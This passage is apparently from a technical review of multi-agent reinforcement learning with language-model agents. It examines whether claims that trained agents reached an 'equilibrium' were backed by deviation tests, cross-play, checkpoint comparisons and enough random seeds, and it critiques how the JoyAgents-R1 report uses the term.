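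In theory, a cooperative agent can gain by deviating in the last of the ten rounds, because greed there goes unpunished. Suppose both players cooperate fully and one of them holds the losing hand in round ten. If it asks for all ten coins instead of none, it gets five coins worth 1 each. It holds the losing hand half the time, so this adds 2.5 to its expected total, or an average of 0.25 per round.

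The agents' average rewards against their own copies had a standard deviation of 8.5 across seeds, so a gain of 0.25 would be easy to miss. The result is good evidence that acting greedily against these agents didn't increase reward much, but it doesn't show that they reached an exact equilibrium.

### Other runs, earlier versions and repeated seeds

Pairing agents from different training runs tests whether they depend on a convention specific to their own run. In a cooperative game, agents may score poorly in these pairings even if each original pair reached its own equilibrium. They may also score well without having reached one, since all the runs could share a weakness.

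The check is more powerful in two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least its side of the game's value, on average, against any opponent. If the first player from one run and the second player from another both have equilibrium policies, their average result must equal that value. So if average results clearly differ between pairings, at least one of the agents isn't playing an equilibrium policy.

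Results against outside opponents can be misleading. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports 1.33 million card games among trained agents, fixed players and two language models. One training recipe differed from the others in how often the agent practised against fixed outside opponents instead of copies of itself. The agent trained this way had the best results against four outsiders (a random player, a rule-based program and the two language models) but was one of the weakest against the other trained agents.

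Playing an agent against its earlier versions can reveal cycling or forgetting, for instance if the newest version beats its predecessor but loses to a much older one. Old checkpoints also allow a deviation test without further training. A researcher replaces one agent with an older version of itself, keeps the current partner, and checks whether the older version gets a higher payoff than the current one did.

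Wu and colleagues' comparison of two Solvers is a test of this kind. The earlier Solver did much better with the same saved harness, so the later one was clearly not playing a best response to it. Passing such a test shows only that an agent can't gain by switching to a strategy from earlier in the run. A pass is also less informative if the agent trained against those earlier versions, as Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents did.

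Repeating training with different random seeds shows how reliably a method leads to an outcome, but a few runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If none of eight runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. If none of three fails, it could be as high as 63%. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split failed, which is compatible with failure rates from about 3% to 65%.

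Agreement between seeds doesn't prove equilibrium, though. Runs that start from the same base model may all neglect the same better answer.

Feng and colleagues averaged each trained model's score over 16 answers per question. This reduces the noise in the score but doesn't show whether a second training run would reach the same result.

### What the reports measured

In another report, *JoyAgents-R1*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a master agent and four specialists to answer questions and use software tools, including online shopping tools. They explicitly claim that their method lets such teams achieve "the optimal equilibrium".

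The table compares the designs and tests in the main reports. A dash means that the number of seeds is unconfirmed.

| Report | Weights | Reward | Frozen partner in training | Seeds | Deviation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues | Shared | Each player's own | Older versions, with Advantage Alignment | 8, or 3 for ablations | Yes, by retraining |
| Tran and Yu | Shared in self-play | Each seller's own | Fixed-rule sellers in some runs | 9 in one condition | Yes, by forced price cuts |
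| SPIRAL | Shared | Opposed | Fixed opponents in comparison runs | — | None found |
| MARSHAL | Shared | Opposed, but shared in Mini Hanabi | Fixed opponents in comparison runs | — | None found |
| Liu and colleagues, CoLLM | Separate | Shared | No | 5 | None found |
| Feng and colleagues | Both tested | Shared | No | Not stated in main text | None found |
| Zhang and colleagues, ReMA teams | Shared | Shared, with bonuses in their remedy | No | — | None found |
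| Wu and colleagues | Separate | Shared, with separate divergence penalties | In some runs | — | None found |
| Han and colleagues | Separate | Shared accuracy score, with other terms that differ by agent | No | Not stated | None found |

In most of these reports, "converged" can mean only that a measured score stopped changing much. That shows training settled, but not that the agents reached an equilibrium. Some of the agents may well have reached one, and the lack of equilibrium tests isn't evidence that they didn't.

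Zhang and colleagues' influence measurements can identify an agent that contributes little, but they don't test whether an agent would gain by deviating. An influential agent may still have a better policy available, and an idle one may already be playing a best response. Nie and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly, but for a single model that wrote both players' strategies.

### When "equilibrium" means better performance

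Han and colleagues refer to a "holistic equilibrium" of decision-making and memory in their abstract, and call the result an "optimal balance" in their list of contributions. They seem to mean that the agents' choices and stored examples improved together. They don't define equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense.

They measured accuracy on 500 test cases and the average number of reasoning rounds. Joint reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 35.0% after supervised training to 44.0%, which supports a claim of better performance. However, training ended after a fixed five passes through about 600 queries. The paper also says that "the best results are reported", so the published score may not be typical.

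One of their ablations also makes the claim of an optimal equilibrium hard to accept. In each update, they normally trained the agents at the five steps where rewards varied most. Accuracy was 44.0% with this rule, 42.0% with only the top step, 38.2% with the top two and 40.0% with all of them. If all four versions had reached equilibria, those equilibria would have differed in quality, and the update rule would have determined which one the team reached. Short training could also explain the differences, and so could noise, since two percentage points are only ten test cases.

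Training rewarded each agent for correct formatting as well as accuracy, and subtracted a penalty that grew with the number of steps after its own. In a four-step exchange, the penalty was 0.75 for the first step and zero for the last. An agent might therefore be able to raise its own reward without improving the team's accuracy. Testing for equilibrium would require freezing four of the five models, retraining the fifth on this full reward, and doing the same for each of the others.
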